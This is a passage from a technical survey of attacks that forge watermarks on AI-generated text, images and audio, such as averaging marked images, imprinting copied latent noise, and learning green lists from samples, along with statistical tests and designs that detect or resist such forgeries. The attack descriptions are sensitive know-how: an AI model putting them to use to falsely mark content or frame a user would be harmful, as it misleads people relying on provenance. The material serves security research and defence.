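A provider could also use separate signals for the two purposes. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) proposes rewriting a teacher's reasoning so that the provider can later recognise a student by querying it. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) leave a trace without giving the student any text. The student writes its own answers, and the teacher only scores them. The teacher raises or lowers each score by 5% of the scale depending on which of two equally acceptable approaches the answer uses, such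 as top-down or bottom-up programming. At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, their test identified all eight students trained this way and none of 40 unrelated models.

A student trained only on scores can't inherit a text watermark, because scores contain no watermarked text. But most distillation uses the teacher's answers, and adding a second signal to those answers doesn't remove the watermark. Anthropic and several other providers are adding watermarks to comply with the EU AI Act, so students trained on their models' text could inherit the mark even if the providers also use another method to detect copying.

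## Experiments that forge image watermarks

Researchers were forging image watermarks long before generative AI. In 2000, Martin Kutter, Sviatoslav Voloshynovskiy and Alexander Herrigel described the copy attack, in which the attacker estimates the watermark in one picture and adds that estimate to another. This works if the detector doesn't check that the watermark belongs to the picture. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of what the watermark encodes. The copy attack was a forerunner of the methods that Dong, Li and Wang (2026) examine in *Residual Transferability in Neural Image Watermarking*.

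Newer attacks differ mainly in how many marked images they need and how much they damage the forged picture. Researchers usually measure the damage with peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. The typical change to a pixel is about 3% of the full brightness range at 30 dB, which is hard to see, and 10% at 20 dB.

### Averaging many marked images

Some schemes add nearly the same pattern to every picture. Yang, Ci and colleagues (2024), in *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking*, showed that simple averaging exposes it:

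estimated pattern = average of marked images − average of unmarked images

Averaging the pictures blurs their differing contents into a nearly uniform grey, while the watermark pattern remains. If the brightness at a given point varies between pictures by about 25% of the full range, averaging 10 pictures leaves a random error of about 8%, averaging 100 leaves 2.5%, and averaging 5,000 leaves 0.35%. The unmarked images can be any large collection from the web and don't have to be the originals.

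Yang and colleagues tested forgery on Tree-Ring, a latent-noise watermark that places rings in the frequency spectrum of the starting noise. They found that the rings leave faint ripples that are much the same in every finished image. They extracted the ripples by averaging watermarked images, then added them to 100 unmarked images. The detector accepted all 100 at a false positive rate of 1%. When they averaged about 500 images, the forgeries' scores overlapped with those of genuinely watermarked images, so no threshold could separate the two.

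In a later comparison on four image generators, *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2024) forged the Tree-Ring watermark 90% to 100% of the time by averaging 5,000 images. The PSNR ranged from 17 to 29 dB, depending on the generator. With only 10 images, the forged pictures had visible distortions.

Averaging failed completely on Gaussian Shading, another latent-noise watermark. Yang and colleagues had classified it as a fixed-pattern scheme, but Müller and colleagues attribute that result to an incorrect setup that reused one key for every image. When used correctly, Gaussian Shading draws a new key for each image, so the images share no pattern to average. Wang and colleagues point out that changing keys limits attacks that combine many samples but cannot stop one that copies a single image.

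### Training a diffusion model to copy the mark

Averaging also weakens a pattern that changes with the picture. In *WMCopier*, Dong, Shuai and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a diffusion model on 5,000 marked images, so that it learned to produce pictures with the mark. To forge the mark, they ran the diffusion process partway backwards from an unmarked picture and then forwards again. The large shapes survived, while the model redrew the fine detail in the style it had learned, including the mark. A final step reduced visible flaws by keeping the result close to the original picture.

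The experiments tested the attack on photographs and AI-generated images, using four published watermarking schemes: DWT-DCT, HiDDeN, RivaGAN and Stable Signature. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detectors accepted 86% to 100% of the forgeries, or 97% on average. They accepted only 11% of forgeries made by averaging. An older method that trains on pairs of marked and unmarked versions reached 94%, so the pairs gave no advantage here. The average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) was about 33 dB.

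A false positive rate of 5% is lenient for attribution. At a false positive rate of one in a million, a detector would need to match 30 of DWT-DCT's 32 bits, or 94%. Forged DWT-DCT images matched only 85% to 89% of the bits on average, so many would fail. But genuine ones matched only 82% to 85%, so many of them would fail too, and a provider couldn't use that threshold. Stable Signature would need 41 of its 48 bits to match, or 85%. Its forgeries averaged 96% to 98%, so most would probably still pass.

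The researchers also attacked a commercial system, Amazon's Titan image generator. They collected 5,000 Titan images and forged the generator's watermark on 400 other pictures, 100 from each of four collections. Amazon's public detector found the watermark in 99% to 100% of these forgeries, mostly at its highest confidence level. It found the watermark in 28% to 42% of the forgeries made by averaging, all at a lower confidence level.

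Dong, Shuai and colleagues reported the problem to Amazon, which released an update on March 28, 2025 to make detection more robust. Amazon's statement about the update does not give the attack's success rate against the new version. The researchers could not test Google's SynthID because its detector was not public at the time.

They also tested a countermeasure in which the provider picks one of many messages at random for each image. With 100 possible messages, the success rate fell to between 73% and 78%. Training on 20,000 images, which they estimate would cost about $800, raised the success rate to at least 93%. These rates may overstate how well the attack copied the messages, because the forged images matched only 70% to 73% of a message's bits, and a random string of 32 bits would match the closest of 100 random messages about as well.

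The attack failed on Tree-Ring, where the detector accepted forgeries no more often than chance. This mainly shows a limit of the attack, because another attack, averaging, does forge Tree-Ring. Dong, Shuai and colleagues, however, suggest that marks tied to a picture's content may be a good defence.

### Copying a latent-noise mark from one picture

To forge a watermark, Müller and colleagues needed only one watermarked image, such as one that somebody else had generated and posted online. They used a public diffusion model in place of the provider's.

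Their first attack, imprinting, puts the mark on an existing picture. It relies on the fact that most diffusion models work on a compressed version of a picture, called a latent, which a separate network (the autoencoder) produces and later turns back into pixels. In principle, the attack works like this:

1. The attacker runs the public model backwards from the marked picture to estimate its starting noise.
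2. The attacker does the same for an unmarked picture, such as a news photograph.
3. The attacker changes the latent of the unmarked picture little by little until its estimated noise resembles that of the marked one.
4. The autoencoder turns the changed latent back into a picture.

The second attack, reprompting, instead generates a new image from the estimated noise. The attacker can prompt for content that the provider's model would refuse to generate.

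The table shows how often the provider's detector accepted the forged images. The attacker always used Stable Diffusion 2.1. The false positive rate was one in a million for Gaussian Shading and 1% for Tree-Ring. Each imprinting result comes from 100 pairs of images, and each reprompting result from 1,000 watermarked images.

| Provider's model | Gaussian Shading: imprinting | Gaussian Shading: reprompting | Tree-Ring: imprinting | Tree-Ring: reprompting |
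|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, retrained on anime | 100% | 98% | 100% | 90% |
| SDXL | 100% | 99.5% | 99% | 97% |
| PixArt-Σ | 96% | 93% | 84% | 88% |
| FLUX.1 | 95% | 66% | 23% | 13% |

When the attacker could make several versions and keep the best, reprompting succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first three models. On FLUX.1, it succeeded 88% of the time for Gaussian Shading and 35% for Tree-Ring.

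Gaussian Shading also identifies the user who generated an image. Whenever the detector accepted a forgery, it matched the forgery to the one user, out of 100,000 possible users, whose picture the attacker had copied. That user could therefore be blamed for a picture that neither they nor the provider's model had made.

Imprinting noticeably changes some pictures. At the success rates in the table, PSNR was only about 20 dB. Müller and colleagues think PSNR overstates the damage, because their method shifts edges slightly, which changes many pixel values. Still, small faces and lettering were visibly degraded. The attacker can leave such areas untouched and put the mark elsewhere in the picture. Reprompting doesn't alter an existing picture, but its output can only be as good as the attacker's own model allows.

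### Why a different model works

Both attacks depend on the two models recovering roughly the same noise. Müller and colleagues found that this happens most reliably when the models' autoencoders produce similar latents. Developers often reuse autoencoders, so models that look unrelated may share one. For example, Common Canvas was trained separately from Stable Diffusion 2.1, but its autoencoder appears to be identical.

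Similar autoencoders don't fully explain the results. Mitsua Diffusion One has a quite different autoencoder from Common Canvas, yet forgeries transferred easily between the two. FLUX.1, the hardest target, differs from the attacker's model in both autoencoder and architecture. Its Tree-Ring mark also occupied only one of 16 latent channels, compared with one of four in the other models.

A provider that retrains a public model on its own data gains a little protection. In the anime experiment, the forged mark grew weaker the longer the researchers retrained the provider's model. It levelled off after about 4,000 training steps and was still strong enough to pass the usual thresholds.

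*Forging and Removing Latent-Noise Diffusion Watermarks Using a Single Image* (Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker needs only an autoencoder, not the diffusion model. Many different pictures can start from the same noise, so the detector traces a whole region of latents back to the same mark. The attack slightly changes an unmarked picture to move its latent close to that of a marked one, and therefore probably into that region.

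The experiments used 200 pairs of pictures per setting on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. Forgeries of Tree-Ring passed 79% to 94% of the time, and forgeries of RingID, WIND and Gaussian Shading passed 97% to 100% of the time. PSNR was between 27 and 34 dB. The threshold was again one in a million for Gaussian Shading, but a much looser 5% for the others. The attacker's autoencoder came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so these results are weak evidence about providers that use a very different one.

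As with text, the marks that were hardest to remove were the easiest to forge. Jain and colleagues removed Tree-Ring at least 94% of the time but Gaussian Shading only 11% to 70% of the time. They suggest that a mark carrying a user's identity needs a stronger signal, which is harder to erase completely and easier to copy in part.

In 2026, Ko and Kim repeated the imprinting attack on 100 pairs, with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as both the provider's and the attacker's model. The attack forged Tree-Ring watermarks 92% to 97% of the time at a false positive rate of 1%, and Gaussian Shading watermarks every time. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) derives the minimum distortion that the attack must introduce when the attacker lacks the provider's model. Other researchers have responded with new designs, such as *SemBind* (2026) and *CSGuard* (2026).

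### Why one picture can be enough

Forgers of text watermarks usually needed thousands of marked answers, and always at least a hundred. A single marked picture can be enough to forge an image watermark, because it holds far more of the mark than one text does.

Gaussian Shading can detect its watermark even when many of the recovered values are wrong. In most of these models, the starting noise for a 512 by 512 pixel picture consists of 16,384 numbers. The scheme repeats each bit of a 256-bit user identifier 64 times, encrypts the result, and uses the encrypted bits to set the sign of each number. The detector recovers the signs, decrypts them, and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each bit. With 100,000 users and a false positive rate of one in a million, it needs 181 of the 256 bits to match, or about 71%.

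The majority vote makes the mark robust, but it also helps the forger. If the errors are independent, a forger who gets only 53.4% of the signs right will get 71% of the bits right, compared with 50% by guessing. In a 200-token text, the same 3.4-point surplus of green tokens would give a z of only about 1, far too low for the detector to report a mark.

Müller and colleagues compared their forgeries with genuine watermarked pictures that had undergone ordinary changes such as compression, added noise and small rotations. The detection scores overlapped, so a threshold strict enough to reject the forgeries would also reject many of the genuine pictures.

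An image watermark is also easier to transfer to new content than a text watermark, because the noise used to generate one marked image contains the whole watermark and can be reused to generate an image of anything. One marked text reveals how the key biases word choice only in the contexts that appear in that text.

### Copying a post-hoc mark from one picture

To copy a post-hoc watermark from a single image, an attacker has to work out which pixel details belong to the watermark. Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues trained a neural network to do this without showing it any real watermarks (*Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, 2025).

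The researchers added artificial waves, lines and noise to ordinary photographs and trained a network to score each clean photograph higher than its altered version. They then adjusted the pixels of a watermarked picture step by step to raise its score. They subtracted the resulting picture from the watermarked one to estimate the watermark, and added this estimate to another picture.

The researchers copied watermarks from 100 images onto 100 others and measured what share of the message's bits the detector read correctly. Random guessing would get 50% of the bits right. The table compares their method with averaging and with Warfare, an earlier method that trains a network to add the watermark. CIN, MBRS, TrustMark and Video Seal are post-hoc schemes.

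| Method | Marked images needed | CIN | MBRS | TrustMark | Video Seal | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 100 | 100% | 91% | 61% | 59% | 26.2 dB |
| Warfare | 1,000 | 93% | 50% | 53% | 74% | 39.6 dB |
| Souček and colleagues | 1 | 100% | 83% | 61% | 83% | 31.3 dB |

Training the network on real watermarks instead of artificial patterns lowered its accuracy on MBRS from 83% to 67%, probably because the real watermarks were less varied.

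The accuracy needed to count as a successful forgery depends on the length of the message. MBRS carries 256 bits, so an average of 83% is far above the 65% needed for a false positive rate of one in a million. The 61% for TrustMark is weak evidence of a mark. An unmarked picture would match a 100-bit message that well about 2% of the time.

Dong, Li and Wang later tested this attack at a false positive rate below one in a million. They also gave the provider a second network trained to recognise forgeries. Between 79% and 96% of the forged CIN and MBRS marks still passed both checks. For VINE, a newer scheme, 14% to 26% passed. The second network was trained on forgeries made with perfectly extracted marks, which looked different from the ones this attack produced.

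To find out why marks can move between pictures, they extracted the exact difference between marked and unmarked versions, averaged it over 100 pictures, and added it to others. They then computed a transferability score from a, the share of bits that the detector read correctly:

transferability = max(2a − 1, 0)

A score of 0 means the detector did no better than guessing, and 1 means it read the whole message. CIN, VINE and MBRS scored between 0.98 and 1.00, HiDDeN 0.28 and RivaGAN 0.08. The networks in the high-scoring schemes seem to have learned a shortcut, adding and reading a pattern that hardly depends on the picture. RivaGAN adapts its pattern to each picture, and its score rose sharply when the researchers replaced the adaptive part with a fixed pattern.

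An attacker with more data can still forge watermarks from schemes that score low on transferability. In the *WMCopier* experiments, the diffusion model trained on 5,000 images forged watermarks from two such schemes, RivaGAN and HiDDeN, at least 97% of the time. Adapting the mark to the picture mainly protects against attackers who have only a few samples.

An attacker who can get an image of their choice watermarked needs none of these methods. Souček and colleagues watermarked a plain grey image with each scheme, subtracted the grey, and added the remainder to other images. This forged watermarks as well as their own method did on CIN and Video Seal, and nearly as well on MBRS, with almost no visible change (52.9 dB). They treat this as a comparison rather than a realistic attack because it requires access to the watermarking software.

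### Forging audio marks

Audio watermarks also hide a signal in a large number of values that listeners can't hear individually. *AudioMarkBench* (2024) defines forging such a mark as changing an unmarked recording, too slightly for listeners to notice, so that the detector reports a mark. It covers three schemes, Timbre, WavMark and AudioSeal. One of its attacks works by trial and error, so it needs access to the detector, unlike the image attacks that use one sample.

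*Learning to Evade* (2026) tested three attacks on audio: creating a mark in an unmarked recording, replacing one mark with another, and removing a mark. Defenders caught fewer than 10% of the altered recordings in most of the creation and replacement tests, and none in the most successful removal tests. Replacement was the hardest attack. In at least one creation test on AudioSeal, the basic version of the attack left noticeable noise in the recording.

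*Yours or Mine?* (2025) reports much better results for replacement, with nearly 100% success at overwriting the original mark. Its attacks assume different levels of knowledge about the watermarking system. Overwriting a mark can make an AI-generated recording from one company's system look as if it came from another's.

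## Tests that look for traces of forgery in text

A good forgery of a text watermark can score as high as genuine marked text, so a provider can't expose it just by raising the detector's threshold. But the forgery's green tokens may be in different places. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, by the ETH Zurich group that automated forgery by counting, uses this difference to test texts that the detector has already accepted. In 2025, Aremu and colleagues cited it as the one recent statistical method for telling forged from genuine marked text.

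### Why a learned mark is uneven

A forger who learns a mark from samples, whether by counting words or by training a model, learns how the key affects word choice only for word sequences in those samples. Suppose the previous two tokens determine the green list. The forger may have seen "one of" thousands of times and know fairly well which next words are green. After a pair that never appeared in the samples, the forger has to choose a word without knowing whether it is green. The forged mark is therefore strong in common contexts and weak or absent in rare ones. The provider's software has the key, so it can compute the green list for any context.

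Genuine text has a slight pattern in the opposite direction, with tokens in common sequences a little less likely to be green. After "the United States of", for example, the next word is almost certainly "America", so the watermark hardly affects it and it is green only by chance. The ETH Zurich researchers found this pattern on average across 1,000 genuine marked texts of 500 tokens each, so a fair test has to allow for it.

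### How the test works

The null hypothesis is that the provider's software wrote the text using the key. The test has these steps:

1. The provider uses the key to label each token green or red, skipping repeated contexts so that a recurring phrase counts only once.
2. For each token, the provider looks up how often the token and its context occur together in a large collection of web text. This collection stands in for the forger's samples, which the provider doesn't have.
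3. The provider computes the correlation S between the colours and these frequencies. It uses ranks, so that a few extremely common phrases don't dominate.
4. The provider gives the first 25 tokens of the text to its own marked model, which writes a new continuation. The same calculation on this continuation gives a second correlation, S′.
5. The provider divides the difference by the amount of random variation expected:

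z = (S − S′) / √(1/T + 1/T′)

T and T′ are the lengths of the two texts in tokens, excluding the shared opening. The published version adds a small correction for the use of ranks. For genuine text, z should follow a standard normal distribution, so it should be more than 2.58 from zero only about 1% of the time.

In an invented example, a suspect text and the provider's continuation each have 1,000 tokens, half in common contexts and half in rare ones, and the green list holds a quarter of the vocabulary.

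| Invented example | Green tokens in 500 common contexts | Green tokens in 500 rare contexts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect text | 240 (48%) | 180 (36%) | 420 |
| Provider's continuation | 200 (40%) | 220 (44%) | 420 |

The ordinary detector gives both texts the same score, about 12.4, because it counts only the total. The correlation is about 0.12 for the suspect text and −0.04 for the continuation, so the test's z is about 3.6. Genuine text would reach a z that high about 3 times in 10,000. With the same percentages in texts of only 200 tokens, the detector's score would still be 5.6, well above the usual threshold of 4. But the test's z would be only 1.6, which genuine text would reach about one time in ten.

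Generating a new continuation for every text takes computation, so the researchers also tried comparing texts with a fixed average from 512,000 tokens of genuine output. This version flagged genuine text more often than its threshold should have allowed. Another version that takes less computation worked when three previous tokens determined the green list. It looks up only how common the earliest of those three tokens is. That token affects the choice of the next token so little that the expected correlation in genuine text is about zero, so no continuation is needed.

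To get enough tokens, a provider can join several texts from the same source and generate a continuation for each. The researchers found that joining texts didn't change how the test behaved. But the provider has to know that the texts share a source, which is difficult if a forger publishes each one from a different account.

### How many forgeries it catches

The researchers tested forgeries of the green-list mark on Llama 2 7B. One forger counted words in 30,000 marked answers, and the other trained a small model on 640,000 marked passages. The table shows how often the test identified the forgers' texts as forged at a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly called 1% of genuine marked texts forged. Most of the texts were several shorter ones joined together.

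| Forger's method | Previous tokens that determine the list | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 1 | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Counting | 2 | 16% | 37% | 73% | 91% |
| Counting | 3 | 47% | 85% | 99% | 100% |
| Counting (cheaper test) | 3 | 27% | 55% | 88% | 97% |
| Training | 1 | 48% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Training | 2 | 57% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

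The three-token results aren't directly comparable with the others, because the researchers used a stronger mark there (δ = 4 instead of 2) to make the forgeries succeed. Training a model didn't reliably forge the three-token mark.

The measured false positive rate was between 0% and 1% at the 1% threshold, and between 3% and 7% at the 5% threshold. But each setting had only about a million tokens, enough for roughly 330 texts of 3,000 tokens. Since 1% of those is about three texts, the experiment is too small to show whether the false positive rate would match a much stricter threshold.

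Passing the test is weak evidence that a short text is genuine. If a forger counted words to learn the two-token mark, 84% of the 500-token forgeries would pass, compared with about 99% of genuine texts. At 3,000 tokens, only 9% of the forgeries would pass, so a pass would be about 11 times as likely for a genuine text as for a forged one. In a separate experiment with 200-token texts, the test caught only 3% to 25% of forgeries. But when the provider's model was Mistral 7B and three tokens determined the list, it caught 45% to 59% at 200 tokens and 89% to 97% at 500.

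The result also depends on the continuation, which the model generates at random. A provider that wanted to disown an embarrassing text could repeat the test until a continuation made the text look forged, and outsiders couldn't check the result without the key. Fixing the number of continuations in advance would prevent this repeated testing.

The forger's choice of model made little difference to the detection rate. The test caught 94% of the 1,000-token forgeries when the forger trained a copy of the provider's own model on text with the two-token mark, and 91% when the forger used a smaller model from another family. This supports the explanation that the traces come from gaps in the forger's knowledge of the key rather than from differences in style.

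The test also works on Aaronson's scheme if the provider replaces the colours with each token's random number. In that setting, it caught about 90% of 500-token forgeries by a trained model, but it wrongly flagged about 2% of genuine texts when set to flag 1%. For another scheme, which reuses one long secret sequence instead of hashing the context, it caught 65% or 30% of forgeries, depending on the settings. The test doesn't apply to Unigram, which uses one green list for all text, so there are no rare contexts that a forger could have missed.

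### Forged SynthID-Text

In December 2024, Jovanović and colleagues applied the test to 2,000 attempts to forge SynthID-Text by counting. They report that its false positive rate matched the chosen threshold and that, given enough text, it caught these forgeries about as well as it had caught forgeries of green-list marks. Providers can therefore use the test as a second check to catch the minority of these forgeries that pass the ordinary detector.

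They left open whether forgeries by trained models would leave the same traces in SynthID-Text. The question became more important in 2025, when *DITTO* forged the mark with a trained model, usually succeeding on creative-writing prompts but rarely on book reports. *DITTO* calls its attack "highly evasive", but bases this on text quality, which this test doesn't measure. *DITTO* also gives more weight to what the model learned about common word sequences, so its forgeries could well show the pattern that the test detects.

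### Larger samples and newer attacks

In an experiment with a one-token green list, the ETH Zurich researchers gave a trained forger nine times as much marked text. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of 1,000-token forgeries that the test caught fell only from 94% to 87%. This is probably because word frequencies are very uneven, so a larger sample makes some rare contexts common enough to learn but many others remain rare. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with the billions of tokens that a large distillation campaign might collect.

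Two attacks from 2026 might leave different traces. Zhang and colleagues call their counting attack "adaptive" because it adapts to the words being written, not to the test. When a context is rare, the attack can ignore some of its tokens and use the counts from all contexts that share the others. If the watermark depends on only one token, as in several of their experiments, the forger can know the green list well even in a context it has never seen. This could weaken the traces, though the forger would still know less about rare words than common ones.

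Huang and colleagues trained their forger on only 100 pairs of texts, or about 50,000 marked tokens. For two green-list schemes, the detector scores of its output moved closer to those of genuine marked text. As in the invented example, a forgery can have similar scores and still contain traces, and such a small sample covers few contexts. However, the training rewards the forger mainly for choosing marked words where many words would fit, which is also where genuine marks are strongest.

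The main experiments on these two attacks and on *DITTO* measure detector scores and text quality but don't include the ETH Zurich test, so they don't show whether the test would detect any of the three.

### Forgeries that don't rely on a learned pattern

The test assumes that the forger doesn't have the key. A forger with a leaked key can compute the correct green list for every context, common or rare, so the text has no gaps for the test to find.

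The test also doesn't expose someone who takes a genuine marked answer and changes a few words to reverse its meaning. Most of the tokens still come from the provider's software, so the green tokens have the genuine pattern. The researchers wanted the test to tolerate editing, because people often mix a model's text with their own. They inserted human writing into genuine marked texts, up to 20% of the total, and in another experiment paraphrased the texts with a program. In both cases, the false positive rate stayed within its limit for texts that the detector still accepted. This protects honest users from false accusations of forgery, but it also lets malicious edits pass. *DualGuard* (2025) similarly describes forged text that keeps its original mark as "nearly indistinguishable from benign paraphrases".

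Some forgers query the marked model or the detector for every word they write, instead of learning from a fixed sample. They can get information about the rare contexts they need, which removes the cause of the traces. The researchers consider this approach less practical because it takes far more queries per text and some versions need access to the detector. They suggest that a forger who learns the green lists adaptively might also avoid leaving traces, but they didn't build or test one.

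### What a forger gains by adapting

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on adaptive forgers, using a different test. The test is designed for providers who want to let the public check for a watermark. The provider uses two keys and picks one at random for each token. It publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other secret. In genuine text, the scores for the two keys should be about equal. A forger who uses the public detector as a guide raises only the public score, which creates an imbalance.

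To check whether an imbalance is too large to be due to chance, the provider subtracts the private score from the public score for each token and adds up the differences. It then recalculates the total many times, randomly flipping the signs of the differences each time. If the real total is larger than nearly all of the random ones, someone has probably forged the watermark. The test doesn't require a new continuation or a collection of web text.

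Milis and colleagues gave a forger access to the public detector's score for every token. The forger replaced up to 20% of the tokens in 1,000 human-written answers averaging 220 tokens each. The table compares a forger who only tried to raise the public score with one who stopped once the public p-value was 100 times below the detection threshold. All the tests used a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

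| Result | Ordinary forger | Adaptive forger |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the public detector | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Accepted by the provider's detector, using both keys | 84.9% | 69.8% |
| Share of those caught by the imbalance test | 77.9% | 36.0% |
| Forgeries that passed both of the provider's tests | 18.8% | 44.7% |

Adapting to the test more than doubled the forger's final success rate. A forger who continued until the public p-value was 1,000 times below the threshold did worse, at 28.8%, because the imbalance became easier to detect. These forgers had unusually detailed access. When the public detector answered only yes or no, at most about 1% of forgeries succeeded in Milis and colleagues' baseline experiments. Their results don't measure how well a forger could adapt to the ETH Zurich test, but they are a reason not to assume that the test would work as well against forgers who adapt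 to it as it does against ordinary ones.

The imbalance test also misses forgers who learn from marked text without using the detector. Their samples contain both keys' patterns, so they imitate both and the scores stay balanced. When two previous tokens determined the patterns, such forgers succeeded on most texts, but with three tokens they succeeded at most 3% of the time. Forgers learned faster from the public detector's exact scores, but they learned only the public half of the mark, so the imbalance returned. The ETH Zurich test is designed to catch forgers who learn from samples, so a provider with two keys could use it alongside the imbalance test.

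## Watermark designs that resist or report forgery

Unlike tests for traces of forgery, several newer designs change the watermark itself, or the rule for accepting it, so that a copied pattern is either rejected or recognisable as a copy.

### A random key for each answer

Jovanović and colleagues found that drawing one of four keys at random for each answer barely hindered their forger. Aremu and colleagues keep the random draw, but their detector tests each text with all r keys and accepts it only if exactly one key gives a positive result. It treats a text that matches no key as unmarked and one that matches two or more as forged.

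A forger who collects answers gets a mixture of r patterns, one for each key. If the forger can't tell which answers share a key, the forged text will contain some of each pattern. In one example with two keys, a forger's text scored z = 4.93 under one key and 3.59 under the other, so the detector rejected it.

To see how well this can work, suppose that each key matches a forged text with the same probability p, independently of the other keys. The chance that one particular key matches and the other r − 1 don't is p(1 − p)^(r−1). Any of the r keys could be the one that matches, so

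chance of acceptance = r · p · (1 − p)^(r−1)

A weak imitation usually matches no key, and a strong one usually matches several. The forger does best at p = 1/r, where the chance of acceptance is (1 − 1/r)^(r−1). That is 50% with two keys, 42% with four and 39% with eight, and it never falls below about 37%, however many keys the provider uses. This is a weak limit on forgery, but collecting more samples doesn't raise it.

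The proof assumes that the keys match independently and with equal probability. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that either condition may fail even if the forger doesn't know the keys. The limit also doesn't apply to a forger who manages to sort the samples by key.

In the experiments, forgers succeeded much less often than the limit allows. Across four green-list schemes, the counting attack produced harmful text that the detector accepted in 64–87% of attempts with a single key and 15–26% with four keys. For a forger who trained a model on marked answers, the success rate fell from 74–82% to 1–6%. Mixing four different schemes as well as keys reduced the counting attack's success rate to 9–13%.

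Much of the reduction in forgeries comes from the stricter rule. In a test with a 13-billion-parameter provider model, using four keys lowered the forgery success rate from 75% to 51% when the detector required a match with at least one key, and to 21% when it required a match with exactly one.

These forgeries often failed partly because they imitated the watermark too strongly. If each of four keys matches 90% of the time, the formula gives an acceptance rate of only 0.4%. The attacks were designed for a detector with one key, where a stronger mark is always better. A forger who knew the new rule could weaken the mark until each key matched about a quarter of the time, which would bring the success rate closer to 42%. But about 26% of those forgeries would match two or more keys, which reveals the forgery. If the forger published ten of them, the chance that at least one would do so is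 about 95%.

The rule might also prevent accidental misattribution. If a competitor trained a model on answers marked with all four keys, the model would probably learn a mixture of patterns, like the forger's model, and most of its text would fail the test.

For images, Aremu and colleagues tested the averaging attack on Tree-Ring. The attack always succeeded against one key. Against four keys, its success rate fell as the forger used more marked images, from 45% with five images to 2% with 200 or more. The 45% rate is slightly above the theoretical limit. Five images can't be spread evenly over four keys, so one pattern may dominate. The forgeries made from five images were visibly damaged, with a PSNR of about 17 dB. Those made from 200 or more looked better but contained several patterns.

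### Sorting the samples, and other costs

A forger can try to undo the mixing by first sorting the answers by key. Answers marked with the same key favour the same words, so Aremu and colleagues grouped them by unusual word frequencies and trained the forger on the largest group. With 5,000 samples per key, forgeries succeeded up to 62% of the time on Unigram and up to 45% on SelfHash. The defence lost most of its value on Unigram, whose single green list makes its keys easy to separate. On SelfHash, a forger who didn't know the scheme succeeded at most 1% of the time with the same number of samples.

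In another test, the forger also had some answers labelled with the correct key. With 100 labelled answers per key, a classifier sorted new answers by key with 38% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing, and forgeries succeeded 6% of the time. With 5,000 per key, accuracy rose to 92% and forgeries succeeded 65% of the time.

Using several keys makes the detector miss a few genuine watermarks. Keeping the overall false positive rate at 1% with four keys raises each key's threshold from z = 2.3 to z = 2.8. The detector then missed 3% of genuine watermarked texts, compared with none for one key. For images, it missed 1% to 2% with several keys. Paraphrasing was no more effective at removing the watermark with four keys than with one, because each answer still carries a single ordinary watermark.

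Honest users may also trigger several keys by combining parts of different answers. Aremu and colleagues therefore recommend that the provider treat multiple matches as a reason for review, not as proof of forgery.

Random keys don't help against a forger who needs only one genuine sample, because an edited answer still contains one key's pattern, and so does a picture forged from another picture's starting noise. In one such forgery of Tree-Ring, the p-value was 0.001 for one key and at least 0.17 for the other three, so the detector accepted the picture as genuine.

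### Tying the mark to a secret or to the content

Attackers can copy a latent-noise watermark from a single image because running a diffusion model backwards requires no secret. *CSGuard* has the provider give each user a secret matrix, which turns the long list of numbers describing a picture into a shorter list of weighted sums. Many pictures have the same sums, so the sums alone don't determine the picture.

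The image generator uses the matrix as follows:

1. The software chooses starting noise that carries a Gaussian Shading watermark and begins removing noise in the ordinary way.
2. At a chosen step, it computes the secret sums for the model's current estimate of the finished picture.
3. At every later step, it makes the smallest change to the estimate that keeps those sums the same.
4. To check a picture, the provider imposes the same constraint while running the process backwards.

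Someone without the matrix can still run the process backwards, but not along the path that produced the picture, so they recover the starting noise less accurately. The target sums come from the picture itself because random values would lower its quality by pulling it away from what the model was generating.

The paper reports that this reduced the success rate of reprompting, which generates a new picture from the copied noise, from 100% to 28%, while the detector still recognised all genuine images. The threat model assumes an attacker who knows neither the provider's model nor the details of the watermark, so these results are weak evidence of how well the design would resist a forger who has studied the scheme.

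*SemBind* ties the watermark to what the picture shows. The content helps determine the signs of the starting noise, so noise copied into a picture of something else should no longer match. Wang and colleagues tested this on MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, against a forger who used the provider's own model. The detector accepted up to 46% of reprompted images and up to 55% of imprints, in which the forger puts the copied noise into an existing picture. The watermark is designed to be undetectable without the key, but this did not prevent the forgeries.

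Bileve, a 2024 watermark design for text, combines two signals. Aremu and colleagues describe them as fine-grained signature bits that check whether the text is intact and a coarser signal that makes the text easier to detect. Pang and colleagues suggested something similar, adding a fragile mark to a robust one. If the coarse signal survives but the signature fails, the provider has reason to suspect that somebody changed the text. The failed signature can't show whether the change corrected a typo or reversed the meaning of a sentence.

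### Measuring the damage that copying leaves

*Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* leaves the watermark as it is and looks for errors in the copied noise. A forger who uses a different model from the provider's recovers the starting noise imperfectly. The study treats this as a problem in rate–distortion theory, which describes how accurately someone can reconstruct a signal from limited information. Its lower limit on the forger's average squared error D is

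D ≥ D₀ + σ² · 2^(−2(R − I))

Here σ² is the variance of the noise and R is the amount of information the forger gets about it. The mismatch between the two models adds a fixed error D₀ and reduces the useful information by I. As R grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but D₀ remains, so in this model even a forger with unlimited computing power leaves some error. The study presents the formula as an abstraction, not an exact description of how diffusion models work.

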